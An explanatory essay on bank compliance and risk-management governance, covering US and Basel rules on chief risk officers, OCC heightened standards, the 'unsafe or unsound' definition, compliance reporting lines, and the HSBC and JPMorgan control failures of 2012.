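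Under the rule against "dual hatting", or holding two posts, the chief risk officer (CRO) should not also be, for example, the chief operating officer, chief financial officer or chief auditor. Read literally, the rule would also stop one person from heading both risk management and compliance at a large bank. The Committee accepts exceptions at small banks if the roles are compatible. The rule does not stop a head of compliance from reporting to the CRO, because different people hold the two posts.

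### The risk committee and CRO under Regulation YY

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large, publicly traded bank holding companies, the companies that own banks, to have a risk committee on the board. At least one member had to be an expert in managing risk at large, complex firms. The act did not require a CRO. The Federal Reserve added that requirement in 2014 in a rule called Regulation YY, which now makes these demands of holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets:

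- An independent director chairs the risk committee, which meets at least once a quarter.
- The CRO has experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms.
- The CRO oversees risk limits for the whole company, and reports emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee.
- The CRO reports to both the committee and the chief executive.
- The CRO's pay must not discourage an objective view of the company's risks.

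Having the CRO report to both the board and the chief executive is a compromise. A CRO who reported only to the board might hear about decisions too late to influence them, while one who reported only to the chief executive could find it hard to disagree.

Regulation YY requires large holding companies to have a chief risk officer (CRO) but not a head of compliance. In a 2008 letter on compliance, the Federal Reserve advised that companies with $50 billion or more in assets should generally have a central compliance function. Unlike Regulation YY, the letter is not binding.

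Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer (CRO) for about eight months of 2022, even though a binding rule required one. The bank had about $200 billion in assets and depended on deposits from technology companies. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed. The vacancy probably made matters worse, but it cannot be the main explanation, because the bank had bought most of its loss-making long-term bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO.

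### Eight risks in one framework

The OCC supervises national banks but not the holding companies that own them. In 2010 it began informally telling large banks what it expected of their risk management. The OCC (2014) turned these "heightened expectations" into written guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under the guidelines, each bank should have a written framework based on the three lines of defense.

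The framework should cover compliance risk along with credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, strategic and reputation risk. The guidelines define independent risk management as any unit responsible for identifying, measuring, monitoring or controlling the bank's aggregate risks. A compliance department that does this for compliance risk is therefore part of independent risk management, whatever the bank calls the department.

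A bank may have several "chief risk executives", each one level below the chief executive. It could make its head of compliance one of them, equal in rank to the CRO, or place compliance under the CRO. The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of every chief risk executive. A head of compliance who holds that rank therefore gets protections that the Basel Committee expressly gives only to the CRO.

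Under the guidelines, risk managers should also tell the chief executive and the board if they think a risk is more serious than the business does, and tell the board if they disagree with the chief executive. Because compliance is one of the eight risks, the same procedure applies to a dispute over whether a product is legal. A compliance officer therefore does not need a separate route to the board, which is probably the best practical argument for one framework.

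The drawback is that the framework was designed for risks a bank can choose to take. Its risk appetite statement has both numerical limits and qualitative components, but the Federal Reserve had argued in 2008 that compliance risk does not suit numerical limits. A bank can satisfy both agencies by setting numerical limits for credit and market risk and describing its attitude to violations in words, but its single framework then treats compliance differently from those risks.

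The OCC issued these standards as guidelines because that gave it more choice about enforcement. If a bank fails to meet a standard in a regulation, the OCC must require a plan to correct the problem. If the standard is in a guideline, the OCC may decide whether to ask for one. The process then works as follows:

1. The OCC notifies the bank of the deficiency and asks for a plan.
2. The bank has 30 days to submit it.
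3. If the plan is unacceptable, or the bank does not carry it out, the OCC normally gives notice that it intends to issue an order. The bank has 14 days to respond.
4. The OCC can issue a public order, and enforce it in court or through fines.

The OCC received 25 comment letters on its draft. Many supported its aims, but banks and their associations objected that it was too prescriptive and gave directors work that belonged to managers. They also disliked having to build one framework for the bank and another for its parent. The OCC let a bank use its parent's framework if that framework met the guidelines and the bank held at least 95 percent of the parent's assets. Other banks could use their parent's framework if they persuaded the OCC that their risks were substantially the same as the parent's.

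### Firms that must name a chief compliance officer

American law is almost the reverse for investment advisers. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring every adviser registered with it to have written compliance policies, review them each year and name a chief compliance officer to administer them. The rule does not require a CRO. The reason is probably the same as under the European MiFID rules, since most advisers risk their clients' money more than their own.

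Swap dealers, which trade derivatives with customers, need both compliance and risk management staff. The Dodd-Frank Act requires each dealer to have a chief compliance officer who reports directly to the board or the most senior officer and prepares an annual compliance report. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most swaps, also requires a risk management unit that is independent of the traders.

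| Firm | Must it name a head of compliance? | What must it have for risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered investment adviser | Yes | No general requirement for a separate function |
| Swap dealer | Yes | An independent risk management unit |
| Bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets | Not under Regulation YY | A CRO and a board risk committee |
| National bank under the OCC's guidelines | Not under the guidelines | At least one chief risk executive |

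The same act of Congress therefore required a compliance chief at swap dealers and a risk committee at bank holding companies. Many large banks are also swap dealers, so they need a chief compliance officer for that business. They must also name someone to run their anti-money-laundering program. Neither rule makes anyone responsible for compliance across the whole bank, a responsibility that still depends mainly on guidance.

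### A threshold of $700 billion

In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), this would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. Because some of these banks share a parent, the number of banking organizations would fall from 31 to five. The OCC first considered $500 billion, but chose $700 billion to match a recent rule on capital.

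The OCC mainly argues that the guidelines are so detailed that only the largest and most complex banks can justify the cost. They specify, for example, how a bank should report a breach of a risk limit and what its internal auditors should write. Smaller banks could instead design a framework for their own business, and their directors would have more time to oversee strategy and large risks. Examiners could spend more time on the banks that matter most to the financial system.

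The notice also cites Jeremy Newell, who told Congress after the 2023 bank failures that supervisors focused overwhelmingly on processes rather than banks' financial condition. Silicon Valley Bank's case gives this argument some support. Supervisors had sent the bank many warnings about its governance and controls, but did not make it deal quickly with bonds that were losing value as interest rates rose.

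The same failures also support a case against the proposal. The OCC's guidelines did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank, whose main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, but a national bank of the same size would fall well below the new threshold. A bank with $200 billion in assets can evidently fail fast enough to cause a wider panic. Its board also needs to hear when risk managers disagree with the chief executive, and requiring this costs little compared with requiring elaborate documentation. The OCC could have kept this requirement for medium-sized banks and removed the rest. It did ask whether some standards should still apply to them.

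The OCC would keep the power to apply the guidelines to a smaller bank with highly complex operations or heightened risk, but it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances" (OCC, 2025). Banks below the threshold would still have to operate safely, and Regulation YY would still require a CRO at the holding company for those with large enough parents.

The American Bankers Association supported the higher threshold but argued that the same reasoning justified rescinding the OCC's guidelines altogether, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026). The association said that if the OCC wanted to keep parts of the guidelines, it could reissue them as nonbinding guidance.

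The comment period ended on March 2, 2026. The list of bulletins from the OCC (2026), which runs to December 2, includes no final version, so the $50 billion threshold still appears to be in force. In the spring, the OCC rescinded related guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from severe stress, which makes it fairly likely that it will also relax the heightened standards.

### Supervision without reputation risk

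Reputation risk (the risk that bad publicity will harm a bank) is one of the OCC's eight risks, but it has already lost most of its importance in American supervision. In March 2025 the OCC announced that it would stop examining banks for it. The Federal Reserve followed in June, and on October 1 it removed references to reputational risk from its 2008 compliance letter. That letter had defined compliance risk to include damage to reputation, as the Basel Committee still does.

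The OCC lists April 10, 2026 as the publication date of its final rule prohibiting regulators from using reputation risk. In June the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) reissued fifteen joint guidance documents without references to reputation risk, according to a summary by RegAlert (2026).

Supporters of the change argue that examiners cannot measure reputation objectively, so they could use it to press a bank to close the accounts of a lawful but unpopular customer, such as a gun dealer or a cryptocurrency company. Without reputation risk as a ground for objecting, an examiner has to identify a violation or a plausible financial loss. That seems a reasonable requirement when a supervisor interferes with a lawful business relationship.

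A bank depends on people's confidence in it, and depositors who distrust it may leave before it has broken a law or reported a loss. Examiners can still treat a likely loss of deposits as a liquidity problem, but they may be slower to ask about the behavior that could cause it. The Basel Committee still wants banks to evaluate "harder-to-quantify risks, such as reputation risk", and the Federal Reserve has said banks may continue to do so in their own risk management.

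For compliance officers, the change matters most when conduct is technically legal but could cause a scandal, such as when a bank helps a client keep debt out of the client's accounts. An American examiner who wanted to object would now need a reason other than harm to the bank's reputation.

### When a practice is unsafe or unsound

US supervisors rely on the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" to stop conduct that breaks no specific rule, but Congress never defined it. In 1966 a regulator, John Horne, described it as imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" include abnormal risk, loss or damage, and courts have often relied on his description. A rule from the OCC and the FDIC, published in the Federal Register on September 1, 2026, replaces "possible" with "likely". It took effect on November 2.

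Under the new definition, a practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already caused material financial harm or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

An invented case shows why the word "likely" is important. A bank with $5 billion of capital sells contracts that earn $30 million a year, but each year there is a 3 percent chance that it will have to pay $2 billion. The expected payment is

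3% × $2 billion = $60 million a year,

so the bank loses $30 million a year on average and risks two-fifths of its capital. Most people would call this imprudent. But the chance of the large loss within ten years is only

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%,

and it does not pass 50 percent until year 23. If "likely" means more likely than not, an examiner would struggle to call the practice unsafe or unsound before the disaster happened. The average annual loss is too small to count easily as material harm.

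Several of the 36 commenters raised this problem. Some warned that the agencies would be unable to deal with rare but very damaging events, and that once harm is likely it is often too late to prevent it. They suggested replacing "likely" with "reasonably foreseeable". Others wanted a stricter test, such as a probability of at least 51 percent or harm that was nearly imminent. One pointed out that the probability depends on how far ahead the examiner looks. The agencies kept "likely" because they thought it struck the right balance between probability, clarity and simplicity.

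For less certain dangers, examiners have a weaker tool, the "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank is expected to correct. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an imprudent practice qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to" cause material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. If a fall in house prices would trigger the $2 billion payment, an examiner could probably issue such a finding. The agencies will apply a lower threshold for material harm at banks that are larger, more complex or otherwise riskier.

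Supporters of the rule said it would help banks set priorities and make examiners' findings easier to appeal. In testimony in June 2026, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, complained that after 2008 Washington had "too often sought to eliminate rather than manage risks" (OCC, *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Activities*, 2026). Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies said this did not match their experience, and that examiners can still mention such weaknesses in an informal "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore.

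Their reply is not entirely convincing, because before 2007 an examiner who noticed that UBS had no cap on most of its mortgage investments would have found it very hard to prove that a loss was likely. But examiners did not object under the old, looser standard either, so that standard did not guarantee that they would act.

In 2020 the OCC called unclear roles and responsibilities at Citigroup unsafe or unsound. To do so now, it would have to link them to likely financial harm. The definition of an unsafe or unsound practice does not apply to individual employees, because hardly anyone could materially harm a very large bank alone. The agencies worried that an employee who lent carelessly at a large bank could escape punishment and then do the same at a small one. An employee can therefore still commit an unsafe practice at a bank that has not committed one.

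The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

### Violations without financial harm

The new rule treats compliance failures differently from weak risk management. An examiner can issue a matter requiring attention for an actual violation of banking law without showing any danger to the bank's finances. If a bank has an inadequate process for measuring risk but has broken no law, the examiner must show that material financial harm is reasonably foreseeable. Compliance officers can therefore point to a wider range of problems that may bring formal supervisory criticism.

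The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026) proposes to narrow that range too, so that only "substantive" violations would qualify. These include violations that form a pattern, involve misconduct by insiders, or have more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, its records or its customers. For a "technical" violation, examiners could tell the bank to correct the problem but not how to do so.

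Filing one report a day late would probably be a technical violation. Wrongly selling a savings product to 10,000 retirees would be a substantive one because of the harm to customers, even if the bank was unlikely to lose much. In this respect the proposal is better than ranking violations by the bank's expected losses. Its weakness is that a violation can look isolated until someone investigates further, and examiners may investigate less once they have classified it as technical.

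The OCC published this proposal in August 2026 and had not listed a final rule by December 2. That day, ABA Banking Journal reported that the FDIC would also limit "matters requiring attention" in its consumer compliance examinations to substantive violations, and take enforcement action only over repeated ones.

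## Whether compliance should report to legal, to risk or to neither

A bank's head of compliance usually reports to the general counsel (the bank's top lawyer), the chief risk officer or the chief executive. The Basel Committee (2005) left banks free to choose, and EU law restricts only some combinations of roles. Since the financial crisis, many large banks have moved compliance out of their legal departments, often into the risk function. There is very little evidence on which arrangement prevents the most violations.

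### Under the general counsel

One argument for having compliance report to legal is that much of its work begins with a legal question, such as whether new sanctions cover a client's subsidiary. Lawyers are trained to answer such questions, and the general counsel often already has the chief executive's trust. A bank may also hope to benefit from attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential requests for legal advice, and the answers, from opponents in court and usually from investigators.

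The drawback of reporting to legal is that the general counsel also has to defend the bank. Suppose compliance officers find that 900 customers bought an unsuitable product. They will want to tell the board, and perhaps the customers and the regulator. A lawyer who expects lawsuits may want a shorter or later report. Both are doing their jobs, but if the head of compliance works for the general counsel, the lawyer's view will probably prevail.

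The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has gone further than most agencies in acting on this worry. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle allegations that it had illegally marketed several drugs. Its general counsel had overseen compliance until then. Pfizer's corporate integrity agreement (HHS OIG, *Pfizer CIA*) barred the head of compliance from being, or working under, the general counsel or the chief financial officer. The inspector general's chief counsel, Lewis Morris, said this should remove conflicts of interest and stop in-house lawyers from editing the reports that Pfizer had to submit (ABA Journal, *Pfizer GC Loses Compliance Chief Role Under $2.3B Drug Marketing Settlement*).

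In November 2023 the inspector general gave similar advice to the whole health care industry in HHS OIG's *General Compliance Program Guidance*. Under the guidance, as quoted in Compliance Today (2024), a compliance officer should not lead or report to the legal or financial functions, and should report directly to the chief executive or the board. Read literally, this would also rule out reporting to a CRO, but the guidance is voluntary and does not cover banking. Kusserow (2023) supported the advice in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* and reported that 15 percent of organizations still had a lawyer overseeing the compliance officer.

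The U.S. Department of Justice, which prosecutes banks, is less strict about structure. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020) says that prosecutors use no "rigid formula" and judge each company individually. Kenneth Polite, who later headed the department's criminal division, wanted compliance officers to have direct access to the board. But he also wanted prosecutors to look beyond "dollars, headcount, and reporting lines", according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Renewed Focus on Corporate Ethics Compliance Programs*. A bank that keeps compliance under its general counsel can presumably satisfy prosecutors if the head of compliance can reach the board and people listen.

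### Michele DeStefano's objections to separation

Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, doubts that taking compliance away from the lawyers does much good. In The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), she draws on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American companies, including banks.

She also argues that separation may let companies hide more from investigators. Courts generally protect a conversation with a company's lawyer only if its main purpose was legal advice. If the head of compliance belongs to the legal department, a court may decide that a conversation was mainly about compliance and order the company to disclose it. If a compliance officer from a separate department asks a company lawyer for advice, the legal purpose is clearer and the claim of privilege is stronger. Her argument weakens both the hope that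 separation will make companies more transparent and the idea that a bank gains privilege by keeping compliance under its general counsel.

DeStefano also worries about the effect on the lawyers. Compliance officers told her that lawyers advise on what a company can do, while compliance officers advise on what it should do. The general counsels she interviewed disagreed and thought their job included both. If a company accepts the compliance officers' view, its lawyers may stop raising ethical objections, or even start looking for loopholes. That would be a loss, because executives often take an objection from the general counsel more seriously than one from a compliance officer.

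DeStefano also fears that separate departments will share less information, and that a company will redraw its organization chart and assume it has solved the problem. In *Creating a Culture of Compliance*, she suggests that the government should instead reward companies that examine how their employees actually work together.

Her interviewees were not a random sample, and most of these drawbacks are predictions. She also doesn't have a good answer to the problem at Pfizer. A bank could agree with everything she writes about culture and still forbid its defense lawyers from editing its compliance reports.

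### Under the chief risk officer

Reporting to the CRO avoids the conflict with legal defense and gives compliance officers methods and data they often lack. In McKinsey's *The compliance function at an inflection point*, a 2018 comparison of 24 financial institutions, most banks rated themselves poorly on monitoring, analytics and reporting systems. Some were combining their work on compliance and operational risk. Suppose operational risk staff record 300 failed payments and compliance staff record 40 late reports to a regulator, and the same faulty software caused both. A single department is more likely to notice the software than two departments, which might each fix only their own problem.

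Banks have also changed whom they hire to lead compliance. Dow (2016), in *How the Chief Compliance Officer Role is Transforming Across Financial Services*, examined the careers of 72 heads of compliance. At banks, 55 percent of those appointed before 2013 had legal experience, compared with 29 percent of those appointed later. The share with compliance experience also fell, from 45 to 24 percent, as banks recruited more people from risk management, audit and consulting.

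A chief risk officer (CRO) who oversees compliance may treat violations as one more cost to weigh. Even a CRO with no appetite for violations has to divide a budget. If $10 million spent on credit models would prevent $30 million in expected losses, and the same money spent on sanctions checks would prevent $4 million in expected fines, a CRO used to such comparisons will pay for the models. The head of compliance may never get to argue for the sanctions checks to the chief executive.

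### Standing alone

A head of compliance who reports to the chief executive and has direct access to the board can raise a problem without permission from a lawyer or risk manager. But chief executives, unlike most general counsels and chief risk officers, are responsible for profits. Reporting to them can therefore bring compliance closer to the business, so compliance depends on its access to the board for its independence.

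Access does not guarantee influence. DeStefano notes that companies often promote a deputy general counsel to the new post, and that the chief executive may keep listening to the general counsel. Compliance officers told her that people were afraid to invite them to meetings because the officers had no duty to keep confidences. In Accenture's *Compliance Risk Study 2022* (2022), 36 percent of 801 respondents in ten industries thought their compliance function lacked stature, though only 25 percent in capital markets did. These figures cover departments with all kinds of reporting lines, so they do not show that independent ones are weaker.

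### What the surveys show

Nobody seems to have surveyed the same banks regularly since 2008. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the compliance principles* (2008), a survey of 21 jurisdictions, dealt more with how banks treated compliance work than with whom compliance staff reported to.

Later surveys covered different groups. PwC (2011) looked at companies in all industries, as did Nicodemus (2023), who reported on 322 responses to a Compliance Week survey. Accenture's *Compliance Function Pressured by Growing Business Demands* (2016) describes a survey of 151 compliance officers at banks, insurers and capital markets firms. *Compliance Comes of Age in Turbulent Times* (Dow and McKinnon, 2019) covers 100 of the largest financial firms. The newest figures on banks come from Bank Director's *2026 Risk Survey* (2026), which polled 257 directors and executives of US banks with less than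 $100 billion in assets.

| Source and date of figures | Group | Under legal | Under the CRO | Under the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2011 | All industries | 43% | Not given | 32% |
| Accenture, December 2015 | Financial firms | Not given | Not given | 31% |
| Dow and McKinnon, 2019 | Large banks | 5% | Not given | Not given |
| Nicodemus, 2023 (multiple answers allowed) | All industries | 39% | 9% | 34% |
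| Bank Director, January 2026 | US banks under $100 billion | Not given | 35% | Not given |

The last figure combines two answers. Of those surveyed, 54 percent said their bank had a CRO, and 65 percent of that group said the head of compliance reported to the CRO:

54% × 65% = 35%.

Many smaller banks have no CRO for compliance to report to. Where there is one, compliance usually reports to the CRO. Of these CROs, 81 percent report to the chief executive, so the head of compliance is often two levels below the top.

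Compliance belongs to the legal department far less often at large banks than at other companies. In a late 2025 survey, 64 percent of top lawyers across all industries said they oversaw compliance, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Chief Legal Officer General Counsel Benchmarking* (2026). Even within finance, Dow and McKinnon found compliance under the general counsel at 27 percent of asset managers and 57 percent of insurers. They explain the insurers' figure by noting that insurance regulators had not pressed for separation. This suggests that banks separated compliance from legal largely because their supervisors wanted it, rather than because the work requires it.

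In 2017, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published *The compliance function in wholesale banks*, based on a questionnaire sent to 22 banks that serve companies and other institutions. The report found that the head of compliance commonly reported to the chief executive, and that reporting to the head of legal was "becoming less common". Over the previous three years, some banks had moved compliance from legal to the chief executive or the chief risk officer, and some had merged it with operational risk.

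It is less clear whether compliance has been moving toward or away from the chief executive. In Accenture's surveys, the share of compliance officers who reported to the chief executive fell from 40 percent in 2014 to 31 percent in December 2015. The magazine CFO took this as a sign of declining stature. But if the earlier survey had about 150 respondents, as the later one did, chance could easily explain a difference of up to 11 percentage points. BCG compared banks in 2020 and 2021 and found all three of its models in use: compliance under the CRO, with a seat on the board, or under the chief executive or another board member. The choice of model differed strikingly between regions.

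### Banks that moved compliance

JPMorgan took compliance out of its legal department in 2013 and put it under a chief operating officer. In September 2016, the head of compliance began reporting to the chief risk officer, according to the bank's annual report for that year.

HSBC made similar changes. Its American bank separated compliance from legal while the authorities were investigating it for failing to prevent money laundering, a case it settled in December 2012. In 2021 the parent group also put its chief risk officer, Pam Kaur, in charge of compliance and changed her title to group chief risk and compliance officer.

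Both banks separated compliance from legal and, some years later, joined it to risk management. They may have found that a separate compliance function duplicated too much of the risk managers' work, or they may have wanted to save money once the authorities were paying less attention. The moves do not show that either arrangement worked better.

### Evidence on outcomes

No study seems to have compared how often banks break the law when compliance reports to legal, to risk or to neither. The closest research, by Robert Rosen, Christine Parker and colleagues, concerns companies that put a lawyer in charge of compliance. As DeStefano summarizes it, these companies felt more closely watched by regulators and were more afraid of breaking the rules, but lawyers were worse than other professionals at designing programs to prevent violations. Lawyers also tended to promote compliance only where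 the company was already committed to it, and some helped uncommitted companies resist regulation.

This research measured attitudes and practices, not violations. It also concerned the profession of the person in charge, which does not determine whom that person reports to, since many heads of independent compliance departments are lawyers. It does support DeStefano's view that a company's commitment matters more than its organization chart.

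A better study would be hard to do. One general counsel told DeStefano that many of the first companies to create compliance departments did so while resolving a scandal. A simple comparison would therefore tend to link independent compliance with misconduct, even if independence helped. A good compliance function may also find more violations than a bad one. McKinsey could not tell whether larger compliance functions were more effective, because the largest tended to be at banks under strict regulatory scrutiny. A convincing study would need banks that had to move compliance for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, such as a new law.

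### A lawful product that seems unfair

Suppose a bank offers a savings account that pays 4 percent in the first year and 1 percent after that, while its ordinary account pays 3 percent. The terms state this clearly, and the bank's lawyers are satisfied that the account is legal. It attracts 100,000 customers with $10,000 each, and 60,000 of them leave their money there after the first year. Compared with the ordinary account, each of these customers loses $200 a year, and the bank gains

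60,000 × $200 = $12 million a year.

The CRO likes the account because it is profitable and customers who don't watch interest rates are unlikely to withdraw their money in a panic. The head of compliance thinks it is unfair because the profit depends on people forgetting.

If the head of compliance reports to the general counsel, the general counsel will probably ask whether the bank could defend the account in court. It could, so the objection may lead only to advice to print the second rate in larger type. A general counsel who shares the view of DeStefano's interviewees might go further and tell the chief executive that the bank should not sell the account.

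A head of compliance who reports to the CRO must first persuade someone who already supports the product. The CRO might estimate a 10 percent chance that a regulator will one day make the bank repay two years of the gain, which gives an expected cost of $2.4 million, and conclude that the account is well worth offering. But the CRO's analysts could also help by surveying the 60,000 customers. If most of them know about the lower rate and don't mind, the head of compliance has a weaker case.

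A head of compliance who reports to the chief executive can immediately raise the objection with the board. The CRO will present a figure of $12 million, and the head of compliance will have no rule to cite. The board may well approve the account anyway, but having heard the objection, it could require the bank to send every customer a reminder before the rate falls. If half of the 60,000 customers then moved to the ordinary account, the bank would still gain $6 million a year.

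Compliance's objection has the best chance of a hearing if compliance reports to neither legal nor risk, though a right to go directly to the board would do nearly as much under the other two arrangements. For that right to work, the head of compliance should meet the board regularly without the chief risk officer or general counsel in the room. A head of compliance who has to go over the boss's head to get a meeting probably won't do so over a savings account.

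## Two control failures compared: HSBC and JPMorgan

In 2012, HSBC had to explain how it had let drug traffickers and sanctioned countries move money through the United States, and JPMorgan had to explain how it had lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. Both banks made mistakes in both compliance and risk management, although HSBC's case is usually seen as a compliance failure and JPMorgan's as a risk management failure, which fits the harm each bank did. Much of the public detail comes from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which reported on HSBC in July 2012 and on JPMorgan in March 2013.

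### How drug money passed through HSBC

In 2002 HSBC bought a Mexican bank called Bital, which had no working compliance function. It became HSBC Mexico, and traffickers used it to get the cash from their American drug sales back into American banks:

1. Dealers sold drugs in the United States for cash, and couriers smuggled the dollars into Mexico.
2. The traffickers' associates deposited the dollars at HSBC Mexico. Some brought hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, in boxes made to fit through the tellers' windows.
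3. HSBC Mexico shipped its surplus dollars to HSBC Bank USA, the group's American bank, which credited them to HSBC Mexico's account.
4. HSBC Mexico's customers could then send dollars by wire through the American bank to almost anyone.

In 2007 and 2008, HSBC Mexico shipped $7 billion in cash to HSBC's American bank, more than any other Mexican bank, including larger ones. Officials in both countries suspected that HSBC Mexico could not have collected so much cash without drug money.

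HSBC Bank USA sorted countries into four classes of risk, and until 2009 it put Mexico in the lowest, although the State Department had long listed the country as a major center of money laundering. The bank did not monitor wire transfers from customers in countries in the two lowest classes. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC agreed was accurate, reports that the unmonitored transfers from 2006 to 2009 included more than $670 billion from HSBC Mexico.

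American law lets a bank monitor some countries less closely than others, so HSBC's American bank did not break the law merely by having a low-risk class. But it was a mistake to monitor nothing in that class. The bank got no alerts about Mexican wire transfers, so its own system could not show that Mexico's low-risk rating was wrong.

Executives in London had better information. In early 2008 Mexican officials told HSBC that they knew of a recording in which a drug lord called HSBC Mexico the place to launder money. The group did not tell its American bank how bad the problems in Mexico were. US law required the American bank to investigate foreign banks that held accounts with it, which might have revealed the problems, but the bank made an exception for other HSBC companies.

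### Payments with the names removed

HSBC's sanctions violations were more deliberate. Staff at HSBC affiliates in Europe and the Middle East sent dollar payments through the United States for clients in countries under US sanctions. They kept the clients' names from the American bank's name-matching software by removing them from the payment messages or by using a type of interbank message that did not show them.

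The Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *District Attorney Vance Announces $375 Million Settlement with HSBC Bank* (2012) lists clients from Iran, Myanmar, Sudan and Libya, and says that HSBC admitted to falsifying the records of financial institutions in New York. Some of the Iranian payments may have been legal. Until November 2008, the United States allowed certain payments for Iranian clients to pass through American banks if they started and ended at banks outside the United States and Iran. But the American bank could not check whether a payment qualified without seeing who was behind it.

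Compliance officers knew about this for years. In 2001 the American bank's head of compliance complained to the group's head of compliance in London, who replied that his department would not support "blatant attempts to avoid sanctions". The practice continued until 2006, despite further complaints from the American bank.

### Too few staff with too little authority

HSBC Bank USA had too few people to check even the alerts it received. In 2010 the OCC, its supervisor, found a backlog of more than 17,000 alerts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the bank had 92 full-time employees and 25 consultants working on anti-money laundering in January 2010. By May 2012 it had about 880 employees and 267 consultants. It spent $244 million on this work in 2011, about nine times as much as in 2009.

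Carolyn Wind, who headed compliance at HSBC's American bank, told a board committee in October 2007 that she needed more staff. Her supervisor then wrote that her comments had caused "inappropriate concern" among the directors. Wind had used the direct access to the board that the Basel Committee recommended in 2005, but that access did not keep her from later losing her job.

Her supervisor was also the general counsel of HSBC's North American business. David Bagley, the group's head of compliance, told the Senate investigators that he had opposed giving one person both jobs. He also testified that he could advise HSBC's companies around the world and report on them, but had no authority to make them follow the group's standards. Bagley announced at the hearing that he was stepping down.

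The OCC had cited more than 80 problems with the American bank's program over about five years but took no formal action until 2010. The Senate investigators blamed this partly on how the OCC classified money laundering. Other federal banking supervisors counted weak controls against a bank's safety and soundness rating, but the OCC treated them as a consumer compliance matter, which had less effect on the bank. This line between compliance and risk seems to have done real harm by making a serious problem look minor.

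### The 2012 settlement

HSBC (2012) described the case as one of "inadequate compliance with anti-money laundering and sanctions laws". Prosecutors charged HSBC with willfully committing four crimes, two under each set of laws. They agreed to drop the charges after five years if the bank cooperated, improved its controls and paid for an independent monitor.

The payments overlapped, since several authorities accepted the same money:

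| Payment | Amount | Also settled |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture for money laundering | $881 million | |
| Forfeiture for sanctions violations | $375 million | The Treasury's sanctions case |
| Penalty to the OCC | $500 million | FinCEN's penalty |
| Penalty to the Federal Reserve | $165 million | |
| Total | $1,921 million | |

The US Department of Justice announced these sums in December 2012. The total equalled about five weeks of the group's pre-tax profit. The $881 million was the drug money that investigators could trace, and nobody knows how much more passed through the transfers that the bank had never monitored.

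The agreement listed 26 changes that HSBC had made or promised. Many strengthened the compliance function. For example, the group's head of compliance gained direct oversight of all its compliance officers worldwide. But other changes looked more like risk management. The group adopted a more consistent "global risk appetite", under which it sold 42 businesses and left nine countries. It also began telling compliance heads about serious weaknesses found in other parts of the group. The parent company's chief risk officer, Marc Moses, signed the agreement on its behalf.

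### JPMorgan's credit derivatives

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of this was in fairly safe bonds, but a few traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit default swaps. The seller of a credit default swap receives regular payments and covers the buyer's losses if a company defaults. The positions became so large that competitors nicknamed one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

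JPMorgan said the portfolio was there to protect it in a recession. In late 2011 the portfolio made about $400 million when the parent of American Airlines went bankrupt. The bank's executives then wanted the portfolio to use less capital. The traders thought selling the positions would cost about $500 million, so they tried to offset them instead. They had bought protection on risky companies, and now sold a great deal of it on safer ones. The value of the debt covered by the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

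An invented example shows how such a position can lose money without any company defaulting. Suppose a bank sells five years of protection on $50 billion of debt for 1 percent a year, and the market price then rises to 1.2 percent. The bank is now earning 0.2 percentage points less than a new seller would, which costs it

0.2% × $50 billion × 5 years = $500 million,

or slightly less, because some of that money is years away. The bank could try to buy the protection back, but a purchase of that size would push the price up further. JPMorgan's traders had the same difficulty. They also kept adding to the position as it lost money, partly to support prices.

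### Broken limits and a new model

The portfolio repeatedly exceeded its risk limits. In January 2012 it pushed the bank's total value at risk (VaR) above the bank-wide limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase to $140 million while the Chief Investment Office waited for a new VaR model. When the new model took effect at the end of January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

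A specialist working for the office had designed the model. Staff ran it by copying figures from one spreadsheet to another by hand, and JPMorgan later found a mistake in a formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the model should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, the correct result is

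0.1 ÷ 1.05 = 9.5%,

but the spreadsheet would give

0.1 ÷ 2.1 = 4.8%.

The mistake halved every change, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. It is unclear how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake, since the bank had expected the new model to produce lower figures anyway.

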